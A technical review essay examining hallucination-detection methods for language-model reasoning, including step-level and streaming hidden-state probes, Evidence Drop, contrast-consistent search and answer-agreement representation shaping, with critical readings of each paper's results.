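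They describe the student's results under such shifts as near random, but three of the six cross-model AUROCs are below 0.40, which means the student often scored correct steps higher than wrong ones.

Such a failure is unsurprising, because separately trained models don't necessarily encode the same information in the same coordinates. A large value in coordinate 17 may accompany errors in one model and mean something unrelated in another. The student takes raw coordinates as input, so what it learns from one model might not apply to the next.

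The teacher's AUROC stayed between 0.901 and 0.917 for every pair of models. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the teacher captures a signal intrinsic to the difference between correct steps and first errors. But the teacher received the labels of every test trace, and centring on correct steps would separate them from first errors in any model. Its stable AUROC therefore doesn't show that a detector without labels could transfer equally well.

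They also trained on three of the datasets and tested on the fourth:

| Dataset left out | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC | Teacher first-error accuracy | Student first-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.592 | 0.625 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 0.690 | 0.513 | 49.8% | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.583 | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.913 | 0.514 | 89.0% | 50.4% |

The student's AUROC is close to chance on PRM800K and TruthfulQA and not much better on the other two. On ProcessBench, its first-error accuracy is slightly higher than the 34.4% it reached when the training data included that dataset, so training on ProcessBench apparently did not help it find the first wrong step.

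When ProcessBench is left out of training, the teacher's AUROC on it falls from 0.910 to 0.592, below the student's, even though the teacher has the labels. On PRM800K it falls from 0.985 to 0.690. Alvarez and Baheri describe the teacher's performance as strong on every dataset left out, which is fair for HaluEval and TruthfulQA but not for these two. The drops count against a universal geometric signature of error. They also suggest that centring doesn't explain all of the teacher's success, since that effect should be present in a new dataset too. Differences in trace length and labelling rules may contribute to them.

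They also say their theory predicts the gap between teacher and student, but it only gives a condition under which the two will agree. It does not predict how often a new model or dataset will violate that condition, and the paper does not measure the relevant margins. The student's failure may have less to do with distillation than with a general weakness of hidden-state detectors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate methods performed close to chance outside their training data.

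### Evidence Drop

*Mind the Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a detector that needs no training. It treats reasoning as a path on which each step has some amount of local evidence for it. A sudden fall in this evidence from one step to the next is called an Evidence Drop. The largest drop gives the score for the whole trace, and its position suggests where the error is. The paper's plain-language summary describes the evidence as the model's internal confidence, so the method is closely related to drift detection, but it measures a change that has a direction, unlike the distance between two hidden states.

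Suppose one trace has step evidence scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.85, and another has 0.60, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55. The averages are 0.75 and 0.575, so a detector based on average confidence would flag the second trace more readily. The largest falls are 0.45 and 0.05, so Evidence Drop would flag the first more readily and identify its third step as the likely error. The paper's motivation is similar, since averaging can give a low score to a correct solution of a hard problem and miss a single mistake in an easy one.

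*ERR+* (2026) provides some independent support for a link between confidence and correct reasoning. It measured the change in token entropy from one token to the next, ΔHₜ = Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁. In mathematical traces, the running average of entropy fell more sharply when the answer was correct. Such curves can distinguish groups of traces, but averaging over the text so far blurs the sudden local change that Evidence Drop is meant to detect. In Alvarez and Baheri's ProcessBench experiment, token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.571 for individual wrong steps, so uncertainty at a step is by itself a weak sign of an error.

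Confidence can also fall at a correct step. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) defines fragile correct steps as steps that are right as written but prone to go wrong when the model regenerates them. A detector that flags such a step may have found real uncertainty, but a test of error location would count the flag as a false alarm. A detector that relies on falls in confidence also misses errors that the model makes confidently, as well as errors in the first step, where there is no earlier confidence to compare with.

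*Mind the Gap* reports consistent improvements on ProcessBench and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, over detectors that average uncertainty across the whole sequence. It measures selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the detector rejects the most suspicious ones, and the trade-off between the share of answers kept and their error rate. Both measures evaluate whole answers, so a detector could do well on them while pointing to the wrong step in every flawed solution. The claim that Evidence Drop locates errors therefore needs a separate test against step labels, ideally with token entropy and a step-level probe as baselines.

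## Does a hallucination persist once it has begun?

After a first error, a model may correct itself two sentences later or build the rest of its argument on the mistake. Step scores alone don't separate these cases well, because a step that follows validly from a false premise can look sound. The streaming detector that Lu and colleagues propose therefore produces two scores after every sentence, while the model is still writing:

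- The **step-level score** estimates the probability that the current step introduces something wrong or unsupported.
- The **prefix-level score** estimates the probability that error has taken over the reasoning so far. At the last step, it serves as the verdict on the whole trace.

Suppose a model misreads a price of £20 as £30 in step 2, correctly doubles £30 in step 3, and fixes the mistake in step 4. Only step 2 introduces an error, but the reasoning uses the wrong price in both steps 2 and 3.

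### Two scores from one step vector

Both scores use the same step vector, a weighted average that covers only the current sentence, to avoid saturation, and favours later tokens, which carry a fuller summary of the step. In a sentence of L tokens, token j has a weight proportional to

exp((j − 1)/(L − 1))

With four tokens, the weights are 0.14, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.38. The correction is mild. In a 40-token sentence, the last token gets about 4% of the weight, compared with 2.5% in a plain average.

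Leaving out earlier sentences seems to matter more than the exact weights. On the Llama traces, using only the last token's state lowers the step-level AUROC to 0.855, a drop less than half as large as the one from averaging over the whole prefix.

A probe turns the step vector into the step-level score. A second small predictor computes the prefix-level score from the vector and the step-level score. It has no memory of its previous outputs, so its only information about earlier steps is what attention has carried into the current hidden states.

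Two losses train the prefix-level score. Write sₜ for the step-level score, pₜ for the prefix-level score and yₜ for the prefix label, which is 1 if the reasoning has gone astray. The anchor loss is

(1/T) Σ wₜ · BCE(pₜ, yₜ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score assigns to the correct label. A score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the label is 1 and 1.61 if it is 0. The weight wₜ is 1 at every step except the last, where a separate, larger weight puts more emphasis on getting the final prediction right.

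The synchronisation loss is

Σ max(0, sₜ − pₜ)² · sₜ²

If the step-level score is 0.9 and the prefix-level score is 0.4, the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.20. If the scores are 0.5 and 0, the gap is the same but the loss is only about 0.06, because the step-level score is lower. If the step-level score is 0.4 and the prefix-level score is 0.9, the loss is zero. The loss therefore raises the prefix-level score when a step looks wrong but never lowers it when a step looks right.

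### Labels written with the answer in view

The traces come from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models answered questions from MuSiQue and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. About 8,200 traces were usable, with just over 202,000 steps in total.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 first compared each final answer with the reference answer, then labelled the steps knowing whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, it had to find the turning point and mark the trace as hallucinated at the end. If the answer was right, it had to check whether the model had corrected any earlier mistakes.

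Lu and colleagues discarded traces whose last prefix label disagreed with the answer. They also removed two implausible kinds of change, recovery at a wrong step after a long hallucinated stretch (typically five steps or more) and collapse at a correct step after an equally long sound stretch. Experts then reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

Knowing the answer can bias the labels. A judge that must find a turning point may mark a step as wrong when it would accept the same step in a trace with a correct answer. The experts' agreement also doesn't cover the discarded traces, which made up about 900 of 3,400 for Llama but only 100 of 3,000 for Qwen.

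The labelling rule also builds in some persistence, because a step can be labelled correct while the reasoning up to and including it is labelled hallucinated. For Llama, 39% of steps are wrong but 59% have a hallucinated prefix label, so at least 20% of all steps are of this kind. This is a sensible way to treat a valid deduction from a false premise.

In one of the paper's detailed examples, the final label depends on an incorrect reference answer. A puzzle about five golfers states that Mya finished second-to-last, and the options name different golfers in that position. The model correctly chooses Mya, but the reference answer is Dan, so the labelling rule requires the trace to end as hallucinated. The reasoning is confused, and many of its steps are labelled correctly. With the correct reference answer, however, the same rule would have required the trace to end as sound or excluded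 it.

The labels also miss the first error in this trace, the model's false claim at step 12 that two clues contradict each other. Lu and colleagues call this a critical error in their commentary, but the first step labeled as wrong is step 24. The prefix-level score rises from 0.24 to 0.52 at step 12, and they present this rise as an early warning. A simpler explanation is that the detector responded to the unlabeled error.

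### How well the scores work

The table gives AUROCs for the detector and for a probe on the average hidden state of the whole prefix.

| | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong steps** | | | |
| Detector | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Prefix average | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| **Prefix state, all steps** | | | |
| Detector | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Prefix average | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
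| **Prefix state, last step** | | | |
| Detector | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.922 |
| Prefix average | 0.611 | 0.787 | 0.913 |

The detector is clearly better than the simple average at identifying wrong steps and at judging the outcome of Llama's traces. For the prefix state over all steps, it leads by only 0.006 to 0.013, which is within the reported uncertainty, and the simple average has slightly higher accuracy for Llama and DeepSeek.

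Lu and colleagues claim over 87% accuracy at both the step and prefix levels, but this figure matches their AUROCs better than their accuracies. Step-level accuracy was 80.4% for Llama, 78.7% for Qwen and 92.7% for DeepSeek. Prefix-level accuracy over all steps was 79.4%, 78.9% and 87.1%, respectively. They also report that the detector correctly identifies 78% of traces, which matches its accuracy on Llama's final outcomes. Since 73.5% of Llama's answers were wrong, always predicting that the answer is wrong would be almost as accurate.

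Step-level detection gets harder as a trace goes on. On the Llama traces, the AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last, and accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Lu and colleagues suggest that new errors and normal steps become harder to tell apart as both absorb more of the accumulated context. Noisy labels may also lower the AUROC, because late in a failed trace it is often debatable whether a step is wrong in itself or merely continues an earlier mistake.

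Over the same span, recall (the share of wrong steps that the probe catches) rose from about 0.3 to over 0.8. Recall can rise while AUROC falls because recall depends on the threshold. Wrong steps are much more common late in a trace, so a probe that gives higher scores there will catch more of them. The early figures are hard to reconcile with each other, though. Lu and colleagues report a precision of about 0.74 throughout and an early recall of 0.31 to 0.34, which would give an F1 of at least 0.43, but the early F1 they report is below 0.35.

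### A fast rise and a slow fall

Lu and colleagues observe that the prefix-level score can rise quickly after an error but falls only after several sound steps. In one trace, the model is asked when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identifies Descartes, gives a muddled account of his birthplace, then returns to his dates and answers correctly.

| Step | What happens | Prefix label | Prefix-level score |
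|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Last step before the detour | 0 | 0.22 |
| 15 | Detour begins | 1 | 0.46 |
| 16 | Invented details | 1 | 0.77 |
| 21 | Last step of the detour | 1 | 0.88 |
| 22 | Return to the question | 0 | 0.87 |
| 29 | Last step | 0 | 0.71 |

The score rises by 0.55 in two steps, then falls by only 0.17 over the eight steps after the detour. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would still report a hallucination at the end, although the answer is correct. The paper nevertheless presents this as a successful recovery.

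The evidence for this asymmetry is mainly a few plotted traces. Lu and colleagues define measures that could test it more broadly, including how much the score jumps when an error begins and how much it drops when the model recovers. But their chart rescales every measure from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show whether the average jump is larger than the average drop.

The training objective could by itself make the prefix-level score fall slowly. The synchronisation loss only pushes the score upwards, and the extra weight on the last step applies mostly to hallucinated labels for Llama and Qwen, since most of their answers are wrong. The step-level score is computed from the same vector and drops soon after a correction, so the vector contains information that the current step is sound, but the prefix-level predictor doesn't make full use of it. In the Descartes trace, the label changes as soon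 as the model returns to the question, so the predictor isn't just copying slow labels.

The hidden states may contribute too. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared correct answers written after sound reasoning with correct answers written after reasoning that contained an inserted error. A linear probe on the answers' hidden states distinguished the two with an AUROC of at least 0.996. An earlier error can therefore remain detectable in the hidden states even after the model has recovered. The probe may only be detecting that the faulty text is still in the context, but that could be enough to keep a hidden-state detector's score high.

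Retraining the detector without the synchronisation loss, or with a version of it that also pulls the score down, would help separate these explanations. If the score still fell slowly, the hidden states would be the more likely cause. Lu and colleagues report no such test, so the asymmetry is not yet evidence that the language model itself recovers slowly.

### Do models recover from their mistakes?

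Researchers can study persistence without a trained detector by inserting errors into a trace. Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning on grade-school problems and let the models continue. Three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, they gave the right final answer even though their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 43% of cases on these problems and 82% on harder ones.

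An error can therefore persist in the written reasoning without reaching the answer. Lu and colleagues' prefix labels can't represent this outcome, because they require any trace with a correct answer to be labeled sound at its end. Such cases seem to be rare when nobody inserts an error. Phan and colleagues found that a right answer followed a wrong conclusion in at most 1.9% of ordinary traces. But only a small share of traces reached a wrong conclusion, and up to 11% of those still ended in a right answer.

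Other experiments find that recovery is common but incomplete. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, and models needed more tokens to recover from it. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, lost no accuracy. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model tested, although all except DeepSeek-R1 became noticeably less accurate. Models may notice an inserted error more easily than one of their own, so these results could overstate how well they recover from their own errors.

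Correcting a trace from outside often fails. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), several of whom later worked on the streaming detector, asked a model questions about technical standards for the internet, edited its hallucinated reasoning and let it continue. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucinated outcome. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. The hallucinated traces also contained about twice as much explicit reflection as correct ones, so reflection did not indicate recovery.

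These figures probably overstate how persistent ordinary errors are, because the study kept only hallucinations that the model produced consistently over several attempts. After an edit, the model may fail again because it lacks the fact it needs, even if its earlier mistake has no lasting effect.

Direct changes to hidden states give more specific evidence of an asymmetry in the model. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) reports Akarlar's finding that inserting a hallucinated state into a correct run corrupted the continuation far more often than inserting a correct state into a hallucinated run repaired it. The experiment didn't use a prefix-level predictor, so a predictor's training can't explain the result. But it tested short completions from a small model, and the result may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

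### Persistence in factual text

In factual prose, a hallucination can end within a sentence. Itkin analysed RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people marked the hallucinated words. A token was hallucinated 90.7% of the time if the token before it was, and about 0.4% of the time if the token before it was faithful. If the chance of continuing is the same at every token, the average hallucinated passage is 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, long. Hallucinations may last that long just because an invented name or phrase takes several tokens to write, which is different from a false premise that the next ten steps of an argument depend on.

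Such short passages leave a streaming detector little time to react. Itkin tested detectors that use features such as token probabilities and checks for contradiction, set to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. The recurrent detectors, which carry information forward from token to token, took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations they caught. By then, many passages would have ended. At that setting, every detector caught fewer than a third of the onsets.

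Itkin also cites work by Snel and colleagues in which the first token of a hallucinated passage was much easier to detect than the rest, with an AUROC near 0.8 for the first token and near 0.5 for later ones. This fits Alvarez and Baheri's finding that hidden states partly return to normal after a first error. A hallucination can therefore continue in the text while its signal fades, so a return to normal hidden states doesn't show that the model has corrected itself.

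### Returning to an earlier mistake

A late step may also revive an early mistake by drawing on it again. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this as one of two patterns in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, the preprint of the work that Sun et al. presented at ICLR 2026. They describe both patterns in terms of a reasoning score. For each token in a step, they apply the model's output layer to hidden states from several late layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped at each of those layers. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these early predictions and the final one, so it is zero if the late layers leave the prediction unchanged.

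They interpret low scores as a sign of shallow pattern matching and extremely high ones as a sign of overthinking. To test the first interpretation, they added irrelevant remarks to grade-school problems. Steps that GPT-4o judged to be misled by the remarks had lower scores than other steps.

Early fluctuation is the standard deviation of the reasoning scores in the first half of a trace divided by their mean. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 0, while 1, 3, 1 and 3 give 0.5. To measure wrong backtracking, the method takes each step in the last quarter of the trace, finds the five earlier steps that receive the most attention, and calculates what share of them have unusually low or high reasoning scores. If two of the five do, the result is 0.4. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, both measures were significantly higher in hallucinated traces on mathematics, science and multi-hop questions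 (questions that require combining several facts).

The second measure doesn't establish that a model returns to its mistakes, because it selects earlier steps by their unusual reasoning scores, not by labels showing that they are wrong. Also, by definition, a quarter of all steps have scores that count as unusually low.

Sun and colleagues combine the two patterns with the average reasoning score and a measure of how the score varies with the model's uncertainty. The resulting detector had these AUROCs for whole traces:

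| Model | Mathematics | Science | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o did better on the smaller model's science traces by reading the text, with an AUROC of 0.70. The weights chosen for the four parts also varied widely across the six combinations of model and subject. Backtracking always had a positive weight, but early fluctuation had a weight of zero in three combinations, so it is a less general sign of hallucination than the comparison of averages suggests.

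Sun and colleagues restarted the model from different points in each trace, and labelled the trace hallucinated only if, from some step onwards, more than 90% of 16 new continuations failed. This excludes errors from which the model would often recover. The patterns may therefore help identify traces from which the model is unlikely to recover, but they can't show how often a first error leads to that state.

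## How does contrastive consistency training work?

Contrastive consistency training tries to work without the correct answers that Sun and colleagues needed to identify failed continuations. It collects hidden states for several related outputs and trains a small add-on to the model, using only how those outputs should relate. For instance, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and a well-learned answer should stay the same after a small disturbance.

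### A statement and its negation

An early method of this kind is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the last token's hidden state for each version. The two states differ partly for an uninteresting reason, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, they subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". A probe then turns the two centred states into p⁺ and p⁻, its probabilities that each version is true. Training minimises

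[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every input, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Because training uses no labels, the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and kept the more accurate one. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one label, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions to mislead the model, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model fell from 80.4% to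 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

However, many properties besides truth satisfy this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions does. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse otherwise, has zero loss even though its output has nothing to do with truth. They also added the word "Banana" to half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, and from many random starting points its probe learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

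CCS may depend more on its confidence term than on its consistency term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on a Llama model from 30 random starting points. On three sets of simple statements, the full loss gave an accuracy of 99% to 100%, the confidence term alone gave 96% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave only 64% to 70%. They explain that a probe trained on the consistency term alone can find a direction along which the hidden states barely vary, so all its probabilities are near 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1.

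Schouten and Bloem measure consistency relative to the size of the values. If a true statement and its negation have the values 3 and −2.8 along one direction, and 0.1 and 0.05 along another, the sums are 0.2 and 0.15. The second sum is smaller, but the first is much smaller relative to its values, and only the first direction clearly separates the two statements. This relative measure lets them find the best direction directly by solving an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Their method performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on a random start, which had caused CCS's accuracy to vary widely on some datasets.

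CCS has since fallen behind other methods that need no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 63.0% accuracy for CCS on TruthfulQA, compared with 90.9% for a newer method.

### Disturbing the end of the trace

Answer-agreement Representation Shaping (ARS) compares a model's answer with other answers the model might have given, instead of with a negation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) present it in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*. They start from the observation that a model can reach the same answer through many differently worded traces. The hidden states therefore contain a lot of information about wording, which can distract a detector. ARS tries to bring out the information about whether the answer is stable:

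1. The model writes a trace and an answer. ARS takes the hidden state of the trace's last token at the penultimate layer.
2. It adds random noise to this state and lets the model write a new answer. By default it does this six times.
3. The same model judges whether each new answer means the same as the original.
4. ARS records the hidden state of each answer's last token, and a linear map turns it into a vector of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the map so that the original answer lies near the answers that agree with it and far from those that don't.

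ARS trains the map without changing the language model. A detector, such as a probe, then takes the mapped, or "shaped", vector as input. Scoring new texts requires no noise or extra answers, so detection takes little compute. On TruthfulQA, training the map took about 11 minutes. Scoring the test set then took 0.02 seconds, compared with 1,032 seconds for semantic entropy.

Zhang and colleagues add noise at the end of the trace because the model has finished reasoning but has not yet committed to an answer. Noise in the middle of the trace can change all the reasoning that follows, and by the middle of the answer it is too late for noise to change much. In their tests, the end of the trace worked best.

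The noise has a standard deviation of 1.75 in each coordinate, so its typical length in Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states is about 112. They describe this as small, but that depends on the length of the hidden state, which they don't report.

It is also unclear how much of the answer the noise directly affects. In the paper's equation for the model, only the output layer comes after the disturbed state. If the code follows the equation, the noise directly changes the probabilities of only the first token after the trace, and affects later tokens only by changing that first one. Two examples in the paper are consistent with this. With noise of 2.45 or more, the model switched partly or wholly to Chinese, but it still answered that Barack Obama was born in the United States and that the white tissue around the seeds is the spiciest part of a chilli.

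### The contrastive loss

Write z for the shaped vector of the original answer, z⁺ for that of an agreeing answer, and z₁, z₂ and so on for those of the disagreeing ones. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction in brackets works like the probability of picking the agreeing answer by similarity alone.

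For example, at a temperature of 0.1, the agreeing answer might have a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and two disagreeing answers 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing by 0.1 gives 9, 6 and 2. The fraction is 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁷), or about 0.95, and the loss is about 0.05. If the 0.6 rises to 0.85, the fraction falls to 0.62 and the loss rises to about 0.47. The answer at 0.2 barely affects the loss, so training concentrates on disagreeing answers that are almost as similar to the original as the agreeing one. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise the loss only from 0.81 to 0.90.

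As written, the loss trains the map only on questions where the noise changes some of the six new answers and not others. If all six agree with the original, the sum over disagreeing answers is empty, so the fraction is 1 and the loss is zero. If none agrees, there is no z⁺ to compare. When each new answer has a 95% chance of agreeing, all six agree about 74% of the time, which makes the loss zero for most such questions.

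### What shaping adds

The table gives the AUROCs of two detectors on Qwen3-8B, first with the original hidden states and then with the shaped ones. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| Detector | Hidden states | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Original | 0.669 | 0.592 | 0.580 | 0.556 |
| CCS | Shaped | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.787 |
| Labelled probe | Original | 0.787 | 0.866 | 0.779 | 0.670 |
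| Labelled probe | Shaped | 0.837 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.782 |

The large gains for CCS are hard to interpret because this detector differs from the one Burns and colleagues designed. Zhang and colleagues train theirs with binary cross-entropy on balanced pairs of positive and negative states. Cross-entropy needs a target for every example, and they don't explain where the targets come from. They also compute the AUROC on differences between paired states. If each pair contains one truthful and one hallucinated answer, that is an easier test than judging a single answer. With normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.75 for single answers would become about 0.83 for such pairs.

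The labelled probe, which gained between 0.05 and 0.12, gives clearer evidence. A linear map can't add information to a hidden state, so the gain must come from shrinking or removing parts of the state that interfered with the probe. This matters most when labels are scarce, as with TruthfulQA, which leaves only about 500 questions for training. But using fewer dimensions can't explain the whole effect, because with the CCS detector on TruthfulQA, principal component analysis reached 0.733 and a random projection 0.684, compared with 0.866 for ARS.

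Results for a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model also favour shaping, though one of them makes it look more valuable than it is. On TriviaQA, the labelled probe scored 0.488 on the original states and 0.875 with shaping. A rival method using labels and the same layer scored 0.857, so the probe on the original states probably failed to train properly.

The gains also depend on settings that help one detector and hurt another. The two headline results on TruthfulQA come from different maps, one with a temperature of 0.1 and the other with 0.5. At 0.1, CCS reaches 0.866, but the labelled probe reaches only 0.736, less than it achieved without shaping. At 0.5, the probe reaches 0.837 and CCS falls to 0.640.

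Zhang and colleagues say they chose the settings on 100 validation examples. But in their comparisons of temperature, batch size and training length, the headline result for each of the four detectors they tested is always the best one listed. That would be surprising if the comparisons show test results and the settings were chosen on other data. A second random split gives AUROCs of 0.877 for CCS and 0.837 for the probe on TruthfulQA, which is somewhat reassuring.

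Zhang and colleagues also created training pairs by editing the trace's text instead of its final hidden state. On TruthfulQA, the labelled probe scored 0.734 when they deleted tokens and 0.792 when they masked them, compared with 0.787 without shaping. Paraphrased traces gave 0.494, and about 0.50 with the other three detectors. They conclude that simple rewrites dilute the signal, but they generated the paraphrases with a prompt for a "subtly misleading version" with two or three incorrect or irrelevant additions. An answer may therefore change because the new text is misleading, rather than because the original trace supported it weakly. Whether faithful paraphrases would work remains untested.

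To test transfer, they trained the map on GSM8K and used it on TriviaQA, where a labelled probe reached an AUROC of 0.878. They compare this with 0.916 for a map trained on TriviaQA. The comparison with a probe that used no map is more informative, because that probe reached 0.866 on TriviaQA, so the transferred map added only about 0.01. The probe used with the transferred map also seems to have used labels from TriviaQA, so the result doesn't show that a complete detector can move to a new subject without labels.

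### An error bound that depends on stability

Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the detector's error rate. Let α be an answer's stability, the probability that a new answer written after adding noise agrees with it. Let η be the probability that an agreeing answer lies closer to the original than a disagreeing one does. The full version of the bound says that some probe on the shaped vectors satisfies

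P(error) ≤ e + B(1 − η) + ε

Here e is the lowest error rate that any threshold on α could achieve. B is large if many answers have a stability close to the best threshold, and ε is the extra error from using a limited kind of probe. If e = 0.19, B = 2, η = 0.95 and ε = 0.03, the error rate is at most 0.32.

Training on agreement can raise η but can't reduce e. Even with perfect separation, the bound is useful only if stable answers tend to be true. If wrong answers were just as stable as right ones, e would equal the error rate of always guessing the more common outcome.

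As evidence that e is small, Zhang and colleagues classified Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers as right or wrong by applying a threshold directly to the stability score. This was correct for 80.7% of the answers. They don't report how many of the model's answers were right. If 81% were, labeling every answer as right would do just as well.

The step from η to stability also has a gap. Two questions could have the same shaped vector even though noise leaves the answer to one unchanged 90% of the time and the answer to the other only 30% of the time. If, for both questions, agreeing answers have a similarity of 0.9 to the original and disagreeing ones 0.2, separation is perfect and η is 1. The proof then implies that the shaped vector determines stability exactly, which is impossible because the two questions have the same vector but different stability.

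If every question has its own vector, a lookup table could in principle recover the stability, whatever the value of η. The difficulty of learning that table is then part of ε, which the main text's version of the bound leaves out. The case for ARS therefore depends more on its experiments than on the bound.

### Alternative answers, not neighbouring steps

ARS uses the whole trace as context but intervenes only at its end. It compares vectors from possible answers to the same question, all following the same trace. Because it never compares one step of the trace with the next, it doesn't measure drift between steps, and its score can't show where the first error occurs.

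None of the methods covered here applies a contrastive or consistency loss to neighbouring steps, or to whole factual and hallucinated trajectories over time. Alvarez and Baheri's contrastive PCA compares correct steps with errors, but it is a projection, not a training loss. *The Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains with a contrastive loss that brings hidden states from different layers and sentence embeddings into one space, but it follows the text through the layers rather than from step to step. It achieves an AUROC of 0.96 in tests on synthetic pairs and TruthfulQA.

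*Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (Song, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that resembles contrastive consistency training in another way. It splits a trace into short segments, encodes each one, and uses a network to compare the sequence with the hidden states of a direct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 on TruthfulQA and 0.79 on GSM8K. It learns from labels marking whole answers as hallucinated or not, and its loss has no term that pulls neighbouring segments together or pushes them apart.

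A loss on neighbouring steps would need a rule for which steps belong together. If it pulled all neighbours together, mapping every step to the same point would be a perfect solution. Pushing only first errors away would require step labels, which are expensive and often disputed.

Researchers could in principle replace the labels with answer agreement by adding noise after every step and recording how often the final answer changes. For a trace with 20 steps and six noisy continuations per step, this would take 120 continuations instead of six. The signal would probably be weaker at early steps, since Zhang and colleagues found that early noise disrupts the remaining reasoning and leaves fewer agreeing answers.

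### Consistently wrong answers

The main objection to training on agreement is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call such errors stubborn hallucinations, which they define as false answers whose probabilities barely change when small random noise disturbs the input. Well-learned facts are also stable in this way, so stability doesn't distinguish them from stubborn hallucinations.

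This limits how well stability alone could detect wrong answers. If 30% of wrong answers are as stable as the right ones, and stability perfectly separates the other 70% from the right ones, the AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A share of 30% is plausible, because Cheang and colleagues found that about 29% of wrong answers on the most popular subjects drew on learned associations. However, they didn't test whether those answers were stable.

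Liew and colleagues propose to look at gradients instead, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make its answer more likely. They compute the gradient g for the name in the answer, add noise to the question's embedding, and compute the gradient again as g′. Their score is

|g| · (1 − cos(g, g′))

The idea is that a fact learned in many contexts has broad support in the weights, so its gradient stays small and steady, while a memorised error depends on a fragile arrangement of weights. A direct measure of this fragility was on average 2.5 times as large for stubborn errors as for facts. The score reportedly outperforms detectors based on entropy or hidden states.

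This explanation may not hold for a popular misconception, which appears in many contexts and might look like a fact, or for an obscure truth that appeared only once in the training data and might look like an error. The score also partly measures confidence, because |g| tends towards zero as the probability of the answer approaches 1. The score could therefore be least reliable on the model's most confident errors.

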